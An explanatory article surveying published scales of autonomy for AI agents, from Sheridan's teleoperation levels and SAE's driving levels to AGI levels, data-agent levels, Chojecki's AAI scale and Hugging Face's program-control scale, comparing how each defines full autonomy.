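# Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents and How Their Highest Level Is Defined

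## What an autonomy level is and where such scales come from

An autonomy level is a grade for how much an AI agent does without people. An AI agent is software built around an AI model, usually a large language model, that takes actions in an environment to pursue a goal, such as repairing a program, booking a flight or searching a company's records. Researchers, companies and standards bodies have published many scales of autonomy levels. The scales typically start with a tool that a person operates and end with a "fully autonomous" agent, but the definition of that top level varies.

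Some of the disagreement starts with the word "agent". Lassiter and Bent (2026), in *Defining AI Agents*, found no widely accepted definition and quote two leading AI companies as examples. OpenAI describes agents as "systems that independently accomplish tasks on your behalf", while Anthropic describes systems in which language models "dynamically direct their own processes and tool usage". OpenAI's description depends on the user being absent from the work, while Anthropic's depends on which part of the software chooses the next step. A system can meet one criterion without the other, since a program whose steps were all fixed in advance can run without its user, and a model can direct a process while its user watches throughout.

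### How an agent works

The model at the centre of an agent takes in text and produces text. It cannot open a file or send a message without tools, which are functions that other software runs for it, such as a web browser or a command line. The harness is the ordinary software that connects the model to its tools. It passes text to the model, runs the tools named in the model's output, and enforces the limits the developers have set.

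OpenAI's *Unrolling the Codex agent loop*, an engineering account of its coding agent Codex, describes a loop at the core of every agent. The harness combines the user's request with its standing instructions and sends the text to the model. The model returns either a message for the user or a request to use a tool. If it requests a tool, the harness runs the tool, adds the result to the text and sends everything back so the model can use the result to choose its next step. One user request may trigger dozens of passes through this loop, according to Vaughan's *The Codex CLI Agent Loop Explained* (2026).

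In an example from ByteByteGo's *How OpenAI Codex Works*, a user types "fix the bug in the auth module", the part of a program that checks who is logging in. The agent might read several files, run the existing tests to see which fail, edit the code, run the tests again, fix a style error, run the tests once more and save the change. This work involves a series of decisions, and the developers could have given each one to a person or to the system.

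| Point in the task | Open question | A person decides if… | The system decides if… |
|---|---|---|---|
| Goal and timing | Which bug, and why now? | the user types the request | monitoring software sends the request after a failed test |
| Steps | Which files to read, which repair to try? | the user lays out a plan | the model picks each step as it goes |
| Approval | May this command run? | the user confirms each command | the harness lets through anything on a preset list |
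| Surprises | The repair breaks another test. Carry on or ask? | the agent pauses for instructions | the model tries a different repair |
| Stopping | Is the job finished? | the user interrupts, or calls it done | the model sends its closing message |
| Acceptance | Does the change go into the product? | a colleague reviews it | software merges any change that passes the tests |

The same model could be used with any combination of answers in this table. A cautious company might hand over only the steps, while a careless one might hand over everything.

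"The system" also covers both the model and the program around it, called the harness. ByteByteGo says the harness manages permissions and decides when the loop is done, whereas Vaughan says the turn ends only when the model produces a closing message. Both accounts can be true if the harness follows a rule such as "keep going until the model stops requesting tools". In that case, the decision to stop could be attributed either to the model, which wrote the message, or to the programmers, who wrote the rule. Some agent scales strongly emphasize this division between model and program.

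### Capability, agency, autonomy and permission

Autonomy scales often mix four properties that can vary separately. Capability is what an agent is able to do, whether or not it is allowed to. Permission is what it is authorized to do in a particular deployment. *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents* (Feng, McDonald and Zhang, 2025) defines the other two, agency and autonomy, separately. Agency is the capacity to intend an action and carry it out, which depends heavily on the tools available. Autonomy is the extent to which the agent's designers intended it to operate without its user's involvement.

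Their illustration compares two agents. The first can use only a calculator, but it runs continuously in the background of an application and does large volumes of calculations unsupervised, so it has low agency and high autonomy. The second has many tools but keeps asking its user for feedback before continuing, so it has higher agency and lower autonomy. Capability is also distinct from autonomy, since an agent with excellent benchmark scores still has low autonomy if it must consult its user before each action.

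In the bug-fixing example, capability is whether the agent can find and repair the fault. Agency depends on whether it has a command line and an editor. Permission determines whether it may change the live product or only a private copy. Autonomy is how far the agent proceeds without the user. Developers often lower autonomy by withholding permission, which is probably why people confuse the two. But an agent may stop to ask the user even when it has permission to do everything, or run unattended for months with permission to do very little.

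The calculator agent arguably doesn't deserve a high grade for autonomy, because it has almost nothing to decide. *Beyond Cooperative Robotics* (Johnson, Bradshaw and colleagues, 2011) pointed out, long before language-model agents, that almost any machine counts as fully autonomous if you define its task narrowly enough. The paper treats autonomy as a relationship between a machine, a task and a situation. That seems right, and it means that a reader learns little from a grade without a stated task.

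Johnson and colleagues also separate two everyday senses of "autonomy". Self-sufficiency is the ability to manage without help, as a robot vacuum cleaner does when it cleans a room. Self-directedness is freedom from outside control, which the Mars rover lacked because NASA engineers directed it so closely. Self-sufficiency is close to capability, while self-directedness has more to do with permission and how involved people are. A machine that can do every part of a job but acts only when a human tells it to is fully autonomous in the first sense and not at all in the second.

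Current authors still disagree about what autonomy is. Feng, McDonald and Zhang treat it as a design decision, while Kasirzadeh and Gabriel (2025), in *Characterizing AI Agents for Alignment and Governance*, define it as the capacity to act without external direction or control. An agent that could finish the repair alone, but whose developers make it ask first, has low autonomy under the design definition. Its autonomy is arguably high under the capacity definition, because the developers' rule has not reduced what it could do. Kasirzadeh and Gabriel separate autonomy from what they call efficacy, an agent's power to affect its surroundings, weighted by how much those surroundings matter. A medical system that suggests a diagnosis to a doctor has less efficacy than one that administers the treatment through a connected device, even if both reach their conclusions unaided.

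Organisations that have to approve agents for use have practical reasons to distinguish autonomy from an agent's authority and reach. *TrustX Agent Risk Classification Framework (ARC)* (Liu, Saxena and Asthana, 2026) gives separate scores for autonomy, "action authority" (from read-only access to carrying out full transactions) and "system reach" (from one internal system to those of third parties). It places an agent in the highest risk tier if any one of its twelve scores is at the maximum. This rule prevents a serious danger from being hidden in an average, but it also puts an unattended calculator in the top tier for its autonomy alone, which seems too strict.

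### From undersea robots to cars

The idea of grading machines in this way dates from *Human and Computer Control of Undersea Teleoperators* (Sheridan and Verplank, 1978), which studied vehicles with cameras and mechanical arms that a person operates from a distance. Engineers at the time could not build a robot to do such work alone, and the levels were a way to get some of the benefit of automation before they could. *Modeling Human–System Interaction* recounts that the levels were also a response to a popular belief that a system was either automated or not.

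The ten levels are best known in a condensed form, which Johnson and colleagues reprint. At level 1 the computer offers no help. At level 2 it offers a complete set of options, at level 3 it narrows them to a few, and at level 4 it suggests one. At level 5 it carries out its suggestion if the human approves, and at level 6 it gives the human a limited time to veto before it acts. At level 7 it acts and then always informs the human. At level 8 it informs the human only if asked, and at level 9 only if it decides to. At level 10 it decides everything and acts, ignoring the human.

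The title of the original table limited it to "a single elemental decisive step", a qualification that the condensed list leaves out. Level 10 therefore meant full autonomy over one step. Later researchers applied the levels to whole activities, and Sheridan remarked with some surprise that people had taken the descriptions more seriously than expected. A single level can't describe a coding agent's whole run, because the agent takes dozens of steps in answer to one request and might read files at level 10, run tests at level 7 and save its changes at level 5.

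Each level also may not give the machine more power than the one below. Johnson and colleagues give the example of a computer that gathers options for a human to choose from. If the computer filters the options and the human can't find out what the others were, the human's choice may give them little control. They also note that the scheme assumes a human is watching and can intervene in time, yet it has no function for stopping.

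Parasuraman, Sheridan and Wickens (2000), in *A model for types and levels of human interaction with automation*, wanted a basis for deciding which functions of a system to automate, and to what extent. They distinguished four types of function (acquiring information, analysing it, deciding and acting) and associated the ten levels with each, which gives a system a profile instead of a single grade. A coding agent that can read anything but needs approval for each edit would be high on acquiring information and much lower on acting. Johnson and colleagues thought the change insufficient because it still treated the functions as separable, even though automating one of them alters the others. A profile is still more informative than one number, so it is a little surprising that Feng, McDonald and Zhang, like Kasirzadeh and Gabriel, went back to a single scale for autonomy.

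The best-known autonomy scale is the one for cars. SAE International's *Taxonomy and Definitions for Terms Related to Driving Automation Systems* (2021), also known as J3016, defines six levels, numbered 0 to 5, by who does which part of the driving.

| Level | Steering and speed | Watching the road and responding | Taking over when something fails | Conditions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0, no automation | Driver | Driver | Driver | Not applicable |
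| 1, driver assistance | Driver and system share | Driver | Driver | Limited |
| 2, partial | System | Driver | Driver | Limited |
| 3, conditional | System | System | A user who stands ready | Limited |
| 4, high | System | System | System | Limited |
| 5, full | System | System | System | Unlimited |

Agent scales have borrowed the step from Level 4 to Level 5 in particular. At Level 4, the car needs no driver as long as it stays within specified conditions, such as a set of streets, a range of speeds or fair weather. If it is about to leave those conditions and nobody takes the wheel, it brings itself to a safe stop. Level 5 has no such restrictions. At both levels, the person is a passenger with no duty to watch or step in.

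SAE International acknowledges that a system's role and the conditions under which it performs that role are independent, and that its standard merges them into one scale "for simplicity". A Level 3 car that copes with mixed traffic and bad weather on open roads is much harder to build than the Level 4 airport shuttles that have run on enclosed tracks for decades. SAE International therefore warns against reading a higher level as better or more sophisticated.

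At Level 5, "unlimited" means that the car must manage any road conditions in its region of the world that a typically skilled human driver could reasonably manage. In a white-out snowstorm it may pull over and wait, as a person would. Even at this level, the highest on the scale, the passenger sets the car's goals by choosing the destination and when to travel, since SAE International leaves both outside the driving task. The passenger may also ask the system to disengage, though the system may delay doing so.

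The manufacturer assigns the level based on what it designed the feature to do, not on test results. SAE International holds that no complete set of tests could establish the level. A prototype designed for Level 4 stays at Level 4 even when a test driver supervises it and sometimes intervenes. Feng, McDonald and Zhang's definition also emphasizes how designers meant an agent to operate. Both approaches have the same weakness, because actual use may differ considerably from the design.

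SAE International also rejects the term "autonomous", because in law it means self-governing, and even the most advanced driving systems follow algorithms and obey their users' commands. It discourages loose use of "control" because the term has too many technical, legal and popular meanings. Most scales for AI agents use graded levels like SAE's but don't follow its advice on terminology.

Kasirzadeh and Gabriel adapted their agent scale directly from the driving levels. Its two highest grades differ much as Levels 4 and 5 do, with the lower meaning independence in certain circumstances and the higher meaning independence in all tasks. The comparison is weaker at the highest level, because "all conditions" can be defined for a car by reference to roads and typical drivers, while a general-purpose agent has no comparable standard and nobody has listed all the tasks. There is also no agreement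 that choosing the goal should stay outside an agent's task, as choosing the destination does for a car.

Each agent scale therefore reflects its designers' choice of which decisions in a run matter most. Some scales are based on the range of tasks an agent can do unaided, some on whether the model or the programmer controls the order of the steps, and some on the role and authority that people keep. This leaves open what must have passed from people to the agent before it counts as fully autonomous.

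## Scales based on skill and range of tasks

Several scales grade agents mainly by what they can do, with good reason. Skill limits what people can safely delegate. If a company removes every approval step from a coding agent whose repairs fail half the time, the agent becomes more autonomous but no more trustworthy, and the company loses its chance to catch the failures. The agent's skill grade would not change. Outsiders can also test an agent's skill before anyone depends on it, but they have to see it in use to tell how closely people supervise it.

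Some of these tests are simple, such as the Tool Dexterity Index that Lassiter and Bent describe. It scores each occasion when an agent could have used a tool. The agent gains 1 point for making the best choice, loses half a point for overlooking a better tool, and loses 1 point for misusing a tool. The index is the total divided by the number of occasions. An agent that makes seven best choices, overlooks a better tool twice and misuses one would score (7 − 1 − 1) / 10, or 0.5.

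Testing whether an agent has reached the top level of a skill scale is much harder, because someone has to decide which tasks count and whom the agent must match or beat. Designers of these scales have made very different choices.

### Levels of AGI and the autonomy they unlock

The best-known scale of this kind covers AI systems in general and treats agents as a special case. *Levels of AGI for Operationalizing Progress on the Path to AGI* (Morris et al., 2023) defines stages of progress toward artificial general intelligence (AGI) by performance and generality. AGI usually means AI that matches people across a wide range of cognitive work.

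Performance is mostly a comparison with skilled adults. An "Emerging" system (Level 1) is about as good as an unskilled person. A "Competent" system (Level 2) reaches the 50th percentile of skilled adults, an "Expert" one (Level 3) the 90th, and an "Exceptional" one (Level 4, originally "Virtuoso") the 99th. A "Superhuman" system (Level 5) outperforms everyone. Generality has two values, narrow and general. AlphaFold, which predicts a protein's three-dimensional shape from its chemical sequence, is a Superhuman Narrow AI because it does this one task better than the world's top scientists. A Superhuman general system would be an artificial superintelligence (ASI).

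A separate scale describes autonomy by how people and the AI share the work. For each level, the paper predicts the capability likely to "unlock" it, meaning that people could then work at that level successfully and would probably choose to.

| Autonomy level | Division of work | Capability likely to unlock it |
|---|---|---|
| 0, no AI | The person does everything | None |
| 1, tool | The person controls the task and automates routine parts | Competent Narrow AI |
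| 2, consultant | The AI does substantial work, but only when a person calls on it | Expert Narrow AI or Emerging AGI |
| 3, collaborator | Person and AI coordinate goals and tasks as equals | Expert Narrow AI or Competent AGI |
| 4, expert | The AI leads, and the person gives feedback or does sub-tasks | Expert AGI |
| 5, agent | The AI is fully autonomous | Exceptional AGI or ASI |

A system's capability determines which levels of autonomy are available, but not which one people use. Even when Level 5 self-driving cars are common, a learner may need a car with no automation, as may someone whose car's sensors have failed in a storm. *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents* similarly treats autonomy as a design decision, but here the system's skill limits which levels can be chosen.

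The skill requirement for Level 5 looks too high if it applies to every agent. An Exceptional AGI would perform at the 99th percentile across a wide range of cognitive tasks, far more than an assistant needs to manage a calendar unattended. Morris and colleagues partly concede this, noting that general systems have uneven skills, so an Emerging AGI may perform at Level 2 or 3 on some tasks and may justify more autonomy on those. Their prediction for Level 5 makes more sense for an agent that must accept any task its user gives it.

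A Level 5 agent must act as people intend without continuous oversight, but it must also know when to consult them. The paper treats knowing when to consult people as a metacognitive ability that depends on the system's awareness of its own limits, and recommends testing for it. This requirement seems sensible, though it means that the top-level agent sometimes stops and asks, which would count against it on other scales.

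One difficulty with using the levels as a practical test is that a system's test performance may not carry over to use. Morris and colleagues rate the image generator DALL-E 2 as Expert in principle, but perhaps only Competent in practice, because most people can't write the prompts that bring out its best work. They still grade it on its potential. An organisation deciding what to hand over to an AI system would presumably care more about the practical rating.

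The second difficulty is that nobody has fixed the list of tasks. Morris and colleagues propose no benchmark and leave open what share of tasks a general system must pass. They expect the share to be very high but below 100%, since individual people's abilities are uneven too. *Measuring Progress Toward AGI* (2026), a follow-up from Google, still cites a lack of empirical grounding and begins with a taxonomy of the human cognitive abilities that an AGI should match. Testability is therefore a real advantage for a single skill such as tool use, but a much weaker one for a top level that depends on generality.

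### A profile in place of a single grade

Kasirzadeh and Gabriel build on this work but argue that generality comes in degrees, rejecting the split between narrow and general. They grade an agent from 0 to 5 on each of four dimensions. The table shows three of them. The "principal" is the person or group directing the agent.

| Grade | Autonomy (A) | Goal complexity (GC) | Generality (G) |
|---|---|---|---|
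| 0 | Acts only as the principal dictates | No goal | No task in any domain |
| 1 | Automates one task, with direct oversight of the rest | One goal, pursued directly | One task, such as a single game |
| 2 | Automates a range of tasks while the principal stands ready to take over | One goal that takes a longer sequence of actions | A family of related tasks, such as board games |
| 3 | Does most tasks alone, with the principal's input on critical decisions | Subgoals, pursued fairly directly | Several domains that call on different abilities |
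| 4 | Does all tasks alone in certain circumstances, with oversight outside them | Many subgoals to balance and put in order | Most domains of human cognitive work |
| 5 | Does all tasks without oversight or control | Goals of its own making, and vague instructions to interpret | All human cognitive tasks |

The grade for efficacy (E), the fourth dimension, depends on both the agent's effects and its environment. An agent that can only observe gets E.0. An agent with limited effects in a simulated environment gets E.1. Intermediate effects add one grade, and comprehensive effects add two. Acting on the real world through people (a "mediated" environment) also adds one grade, and acting on the physical world directly adds two. An agent with comprehensive effects on the physical world, such as a controller with full command of critical infrastructure, therefore gets the maximum grade, E.5.

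Their profile of a Waymo self-driving car shows how the dimensions work together.

- **Autonomy, A.4.** The car chooses routes, avoids obstacles and handles unexpected situations without a human driver. It falls short of A.5 because Waymo keeps remote monitoring, and the car may request help in unusual cases.
- **Efficacy, E.4.** The car acts directly on the physical world, often irreversibly, and its mistakes can hurt people. Its effects don't extend beyond transport, so they count as intermediate. On the scheme above, that is 1 + 1 + 2 = 4.
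- **Goal complexity, GC.4.** Its main goal is to deliver passengers safely. This involves planning a route, avoiding obstacles and obeying traffic rules, while trading off safety, speed and comfort as conditions change.
- **Generality, G.2.** It can do the related tasks that make up driving, and nothing else.

The resulting profile, A.4, E.4, GC.4 and G.2, would be hard to express as a single number. Claude 3.5 Sonnet, a 2024 language model that Kasirzadeh and Gabriel assess with its tools switched on, has A.3, E.3, GC.4 and G.3, which makes it less autonomous than the car but more general. AlphaGo, the program that mastered the board game Go, has A.3, E.1, GC.2 and G.1. It has the same autonomy grade as Claude because it chooses its moves alone but needs people to start and end games and deal with technical problems.

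The four dimensions don't measure how well an agent performs compared with people. AlphaGo's play was superhuman, but a mediocre Go program that ran in the same way could have nearly the same profile. Anyone using these profiles to decide which tasks to hand over to an agent would also need a measure of performance, such as the percentiles in Morris and colleagues' scale.

The wording of A.5 is ambiguous too. "All tasks" could mean every task in the agent's own line of work, or every task there is. The first reading makes full autonomy much less demanding, since a car that could drive anywhere without monitoring would reach A.5 while staying at G.2. On the second reading, A.5 would require G.5, the highest level of generality. The first is probably intended, since otherwise there would be little reason to grade generality separately.

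A.5 also doesn't obviously require an agent to choose its own goals, because that ability belongs to GC.5. An agent could take every goal from its principal, carry out all the work unsupervised, and still have the highest grade for autonomy. Kasirzadeh and Gabriel don't recommend building A.5 agents except under strict conditions, but some fairly ordinary agents would meet their definition.

### All conditions, or new methods

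Mirsky (2025), in *Artificial Intelligent Disobedience*, also starts from the driving levels but focuses on agents as teammates. The scale ranks agents by how far they can make decisions independently of the people they work with.

At L0 a factory arm repeats fixed motions even if the part is missing. At L1 a grammar checker suggests corrections and waits for approval. At L2 a robot vacuum cleans alone but needs help with new obstacles. At L3 a surgical robot stitches a wound, and at L4 a warehouse robot runs continuously while supervisors can override it. Mirsky's example of L5, full autonomy in all conditions, is a digital agronomist. It collects data from satellites and sensors, decides when to plant, irrigate and harvest, directs the machinery, and revises its long-term strategy without human oversight.

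The step to L3 matters more than its place in the middle of the scale suggests, because the robot must recognise when a situation is beyond its abilities. The surgical robot itself decides when to hand back control, and it must call a surgeon if it meets unexpected bleeding or anything else outside the standard procedure. A robot that stitches very well but judges its own limits poorly would be dangerous at L3 but useful at L2, where people decide when it works. Tests of average performance could easily miss this weakness, because it shows only in the rare situations that the robot can't handle.

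Morris and colleagues also want an agent at their top level to know when to hand back control. In Mirsky's scheme, this ability seems to lose its purpose at the top level, since an agent that copes with all conditions never needs to hand back control. That depends largely on how literally one takes "all conditions". No farm system will be ready for every flood, pest and legal dispute. An AI agronomist that asked about the one case in a thousand it didn't understand would be a better agronomist, but asking might drop it to L3 in Mirsky's scheme.

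Mirsky assumes that every agent above L0, including one at L5, has a "persistent mission", a standing set of objectives, and stays committed to cooperating with its teammates. The paper is mainly about when an agent should disobey instructions for the sake of that mission, as a guide dog does when it refuses to step in front of a car. An L5 agent makes every decision except what its mission is. It has no instructions or constraints to disobey, so it could disobey only by rejecting the mission itself.

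Mirsky's L5 requires an agent to handle a wide range of conditions but not a wide range of tasks, since the agronomist only farms. A scale for data agents, which manage databases and clean, combine and analyse data, has a more ambitious top level. *A Survey of Data Agents* (Zhu, Wang and colleagues, 2025) sorts these agents into six levels according to who designs the workflow, who carries it out and who supervises.

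At L0 people do all the work. An L1 agent answers questions, for example by writing a database query that a person checks and runs. An L2 agent can run queries itself and use the results to correct them, but within a workflow that people designed. At L3 the agent also designs the workflow. Given a goal such as "analyze customer churn" (why customers leave), it would work out every step from finding the data to reporting the answer, while people supervise. At L4 people no longer supervise, and the agent also looks for problems worth solving instead of waiting for requests.

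At L4, the agent chooses the problem, plans the work and does it without supervision. At L5, it also invents new methods and advances the state of the art in data science. Zhu and colleagues say that L5 makes any human involvement unnecessary, but it's unclear what involvement was left at L4. The step from L4 to L5 seems to be an increase in skill rather than autonomy, since most human data scientists don't invent new paradigms and are still considered fully autonomous.

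L3 also combines control with breadth. The agent must design its own workflows and cover the full range of data work, from tuning a database to writing a report. When Zhu and colleagues wrote the survey, they found no system that fully met this standard, only "Proto-L3" systems. These fell short partly because most relied on operations their developers had defined in advance, and because they handled analysis but little database management. An agent that designed its own analyses perfectly would still fail L3 if it could not do the other kinds of data work.

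### A scale with numerical gates

In *An Operational Kardashev-Style Scale for Autonomous AI*, Chojecki (2025) objects that popular scales of AI progress describe levels without measuring them. The title refers to the Kardashev scale, which ranks civilisations by the energy they can use. Chojecki's Autonomous AI (AAI) scale has five main levels: fixed scripts (AAI-0), agents built on language models (AAI-1), agents that improve themselves (AAI-2), "Baby AGI" (AAI-3) and full AGI (AAI-4). Superintelligence (AAI-5) lies beyond the main scale.

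An agent attempts a set of tasks, and testers score it from 0 to 1 on ten "axes". They convert each raw result *r* to a score with the formula (*r* − *L*) / (*U* − *L*), setting scores below 0 to 0 and scores above 1 to 1. *L* is the result of a good baseline system and *U* is a target, such as the performance of a team of experts. The table gives the axes, the thresholds for AAI-2 and AAI-4, and the scores Chojecki gives an imaginary self-improving agent.

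| Axis | What it measures | AAI-2 | Example agent | AAI-4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Autonomy | Actions taken without interruption, up to a cap | 0.60 | 0.68 | 0.90 |
| Generality | Share of task families in which quality is adequate | 0.30 | 0.36 | 0.90 |
| Planning | Length of the chains of dependent steps it completes | 0.50 | 0.54 | 0.90 |
| Memory | How well it retains and retrieves information over days | 0.50 | 0.51 | 0.85 |
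| Tool economy | Range of tools it uses successfully as their interfaces change | 0.50 | 0.63 | 0.80 |
| Self-revision | Gains from changes it makes to itself | above 0 | 0.27 | 0.60 |
| Sociality | Improvement when several agents work together | 0.20 | 0.23 | 0.70 |
| Embodiment | Reliability and safety of a physical robot | optional | none | optional |
| World-model fidelity | Accuracy of the probabilities it states | 0.60 | 0.61 | 0.85 |
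| Economic throughput | Good-quality tasks completed per unit of cost | 0.40 | 0.42 | 0.80 |

The example agent clears every AAI-2 threshold, some of them narrowly. It still has to pass two further tests.

One concerns the rate of self-improvement, which Chojecki calls κ (kappa). The axis scores combine into an index *C*, and κ is the increase in *C* divided by the resources the agent used to achieve it, such as computing time and fees. The index is a weighted geometric mean, so an agent with uneven scores gets a lower result than it would from an ordinary average. With two equally weighted axes at 0.9 and 0.1, the ordinary average would be 0.5, but the geometric mean is the square root of 0.09, or 0.3. For AAI-2, κ must stay above zero for at least seven consecutive days in at least one domain. The example agent has a κ of 0.007 (95% confidence interval 0.004 to 0.010) for nine days.

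The other is "maintenance closure", which requires the agent to keep at least 80% of its original index for seven days while websites and software libraries change around it, with no human repairs. The example agent passes with 86%, and its level is AAI-2.

Self-revision is the axis that most distinguishes this scale from the others. Testers score it by separating the agent's own improvement from luck and human help. In Chojecki's example, an agent builds itself a new indexing tool, and its retrieval score then rises from 0.78 to 0.84. Over the same period, a frozen copy of the agent improves from 0.78 to 0.80, so only 0.04 of the gain is due to the change. Testers multiply this 0.04 by the share of the revision that the agent proposed, carried out and checked without people. If that share is 0.9, the credit is 0.036.

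The gates at AAI-3 and AAI-4 require κ to reach a minimum that testers publish in advance, but Chojecki gives no value for it. Testers also choose the baselines and targets, so two laboratories could place the same agent at different levels without either making a mistake. Every score in the illustration is synthetic, and Chojecki tested no real agents.

Even the synthetic scores have problems. A scripted office bot in the illustration scores 0.98 for autonomy, well above the AAI-4 threshold, and zero for self-revision and sociality. Chojecki gives its index as 0.13, but the index is a geometric mean, which is zero if any score is zero, so either the table or the formula needs correcting. A more advanced "Orchestrator" supposedly approaches AAI-3, but it misses eight of the nine default thresholds that apply to software.

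On the autonomy axis, an agent that finishes a whole job in 25 actions without interruption gets the same raw score as one that is interrupted after 25 actions. With a cap of 50 actions, both score 0.5. Chojecki recommends choosing the cap to suit the domain and reporting the share of tasks completed without human help. That share seems to be a better measure than the raw score.

For AAI-4, an agent must match human professionals in every family of tasks, deliver whole projects at a cost competitive with expert teams, and sustain its self-improvement across domains. For AAI-5, it must also beat groups of experts by a statistically clear margin. Chojecki proves that an AAI-3 agent will reach AAI-5 in a finite time if each axis score keeps rising at some minimum rate until it passes its threshold, and the agent's margin over experts does the same. This would make AAI-3 the important level,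 but the conclusion follows almost directly from the assumptions. The proof doesn't address the harder question of whether real agents would keep improving in this way.

A later version of the scale, in *The Geometry of Benchmarks* (2025), uses the agent's worst result within each family of abilities instead of the average, and an agent must pass a threshold in every family to reach a level. *Empowering Biomedical Discovery with AI Agents* (2024) has a similar rule for laboratory agents: an agent with Level 3 skill at experiments but Level 2 skill at reasoning is rated Level 2. This is a reasonable precaution when all the skills contribute to one job, since an agent that runs experiments well but reasons poorly will waste materials testing poor hypotheses. It makes less sense for a general scale, where a weakness in one area may be irrelevant to the agent's task.

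### Testing the top levels against each other

The five top levels differ in more than wording. For the AAI scale, the table uses AAI-4, the top of its main range.

| Top level | Human oversight | Range of tasks | Skill compared with people | Invention or self-improvement |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Morris and colleagues, Level 5 | Not continuous, but the agent consults people | Probably broad | Probably 99th percentile or higher | Not required |
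| Kasirzadeh and Gabriel, A.5 | None | "All tasks" | Not graded | Not required |
| Mirsky, L5 | None | One job, in all conditions | Not graded | Revises its strategy |
| Zhu and colleagues, L5 | None | All data work | Advances the state of the art | Invents methods |
| Chojecki, AAI-4 | Little | Every family in the test | Matches professionals | Sustained self-improvement |

Suppose a bank has an agent that monitors its databases, finds and fixes faults, and produces whatever analyses seem useful. It works unsupervised and handles everything that happens at the bank, but it uses only standard methods and never modifies itself. Mirsky would probably rate it L5. It is A.5 if "all tasks" means all tasks in its line of work. Zhu and colleagues would rate it no higher than L4, because it invents nothing. On the AAI scale it can't get past AAI-1, because AAI-2 requires self-improvement. The same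 agent can therefore be at the top of one scale and one step from the bottom of another, even when everyone agrees on what it does.

The opposite case is a research system that devises better database methods than any expert but waits for a scientist to approve each experiment. It has the inventiveness required at L5 of the data agents scale but not the independence required at L4. Skill and autonomy also differ in real systems. Mirsky observes that grammar checkers, which are at L1, often apply the rules better than their users do. AlphaGo, which beat the best human players, was rated A.3.

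Absence of oversight doesn't work well as the only criterion either. Mirsky puts a factory arm that runs without help at L0, while Chojecki gives a scripted bot that does much the same in software a score of 0.98 for autonomy. The ratings differ because Mirsky looks for decisions and Chojecki counts uninterrupted actions. Mirsky's answer seems closer to what people mean by autonomy, for the same reason that the unattended calculator seemed to deserve a low grade.

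The same reasoning gives the best argument for including some breadth in a definition of full autonomy. An agent that handles varied and unexpected situations takes over more decisions when people withdraw. The case for including superhuman skill is weaker, because people often hand whole jobs to merely competent colleagues. The case for including invention and self-improvement is the weakest, because an agent can have either one and still need permission for everything it does, although they may well matter more for safety than anything else on these scales.

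Chojecki proposes a measure, the "delegability frontier", that would avoid much of this trouble by keeping skill and oversight separate. Testers set a standard of quality, then allow the agent less and less human help and record the best quality it can reach with each amount. If the most help allowed is an average of ten interventions per task, an autonomy demand of 0.7 allows three and a demand of 1 allows none. An agent that meets the standard with three interventions but not with two is ready for a demand of 0.7. Unlike a level such as AAI-2 or A.4, that figure could help a manager decide how many staff to keep on hand.

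## Scales based on who controls the program

Other scales grade an agent by how much of its program the AI model controls, regardless of how well the model performs. In ordinary software, programmers fix the program flow in advance, meaning the order and conditions in which steps run. But they can also write software that uses a language model's output to choose what runs next, which gives the model control over part of the flow.

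Four researchers at Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and makes open-source software for using them, turned this idea into a five-level scale. Their paper, *Fully Autonomous AI Agents Should Not be Developed* (Mitchell, Ghosh and colleagues, 2025), gives a line of example code for each level and lists who is in control.

| Level | Example code | People control | The system controls |
|---|---|---|---|
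| Simple processor | `print_llm_output(llm_response)` | Everything | Nothing |
| Router | `if llm_decision(): path_a() else: path_b()` | How functions are done | When |
| Tool call | `run_function(llm_chosen_tool, llm_chosen_args)` | What functions are done | How |
| Multi-step agent | `while should_continue(): execute_next_step()` | What functions exist | Which to do, when and how |
| Fully autonomous agent | `create_code(user_request); execute()` | Nothing listed | Everything |

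A function is a part of a program that does one job. In these examples, a name followed by brackets runs the function with that name, and anything inside the brackets is its input. "LLM" stands for large language model.

### One request at five levels

Hugging Face's *What are agents?*, a guide to the company's agent-building software smolagents, gives an example of a request that fixed programs handle badly. A customer of a surfing company can come on Monday, but has forgotten a passport and may not arrive until Wednesday. The customer asks if the company can take them and their luggage surfing on Tuesday morning, with cancellation insurance. Here is how a system at each level might deal with this request.

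A simple processor, the zero point of the scale, sends the user's message to the model and prints the text that comes back. If the user asks about Tuesday's bookings, the model can't look them up, so its reply is unlikely to be much use. The developers wrote the program to call the model once and display the result, and nothing in the reply can change that. Mitchell and colleagues define an agent as software that can create plans suited to its context in unpredictable environments, which a simple processor doesn't do.

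With a router, the model's answer determines which of two paths the program takes. The `if` and `else` in the code mean "if the answer is yes, do this, otherwise do that". Path A might search the company's information pages, and path B might open a contact form for the sales team. The model would probably send the customer to the sales form. The developers control how each path works because they wrote both, while the model controls only whether each path runs, which is what "when" means in the table.

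In a tool call, the model names a tool and supplies its arguments ("args"), the details the tool needs. For this request, it might name the staff calendar and supply "Tuesday morning". The program then looks up which instructors are free. It makes only this one call, at the point where the developers put it, so the customer learns nothing about the insurance.

The table's entry for the tool call level doesn't quite match its code. According to the entry, people control what functions are done, but the code lets the model choose the tool, and so which function runs. An example that matched the entry would fix the tool and let the model choose only the arguments. The order of the rows also implies that a tool call gives the system more control than a router does, which isn't obvious. According to the table, a router gives the system control over when functions are done but not how, while a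 tool call gives it control over how but not when.

A multi-step agent has both kinds. The `while` loop repeats a step as long as a condition holds, and here the condition depends on the model's output. The fuller code from Hugging Face is the same loop that runs Codex. In this loop, the model receives the result of each action before choosing the next.

For the surfing company, Hugging Face suggests a weather service, a map service for travel distances, a dashboard of staff availability and a search tool for the company's own documents. The agent might find an instructor who is free on Tuesday, check the forecast, look up the insurance terms and reply that the booking is possible but that the policy doesn't cover a forgotten passport. The model chooses the order of these steps, so if every instructor had been busy, it could have skipped the forecast and checked Thursday instead. But it can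 use only the four tools the developers chose.

Developers can also restrict the model's control over when the loop ends. Hugging Face's *Agents*, a tour of the same software, explains that an agent runs until it gives a final answer or reaches a maximum number of steps. Developers can add a check on the final answer, and the run continues if the answer fails. For example, the company could reject any reply that doesn't include a price.

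A fully autonomous agent writes a new program for the request and runs it. For the surfer, it might write one that goes through each possible arrival day, finds the instructors and vans available after that day, and compares the cost of the trip with and without insurance. No one at the company had written a function for comparing arrival days before the model did.

The code for this level begins with a user's request, so a person still sets the goal. The code also has no loop, so if the scale is taken literally, a system that writes one short script and stops would rank above an agent that spends a week calling tools from a list. This probably matters little in practice, since agents that write code usually run in a loop as well.

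### How the top level changed

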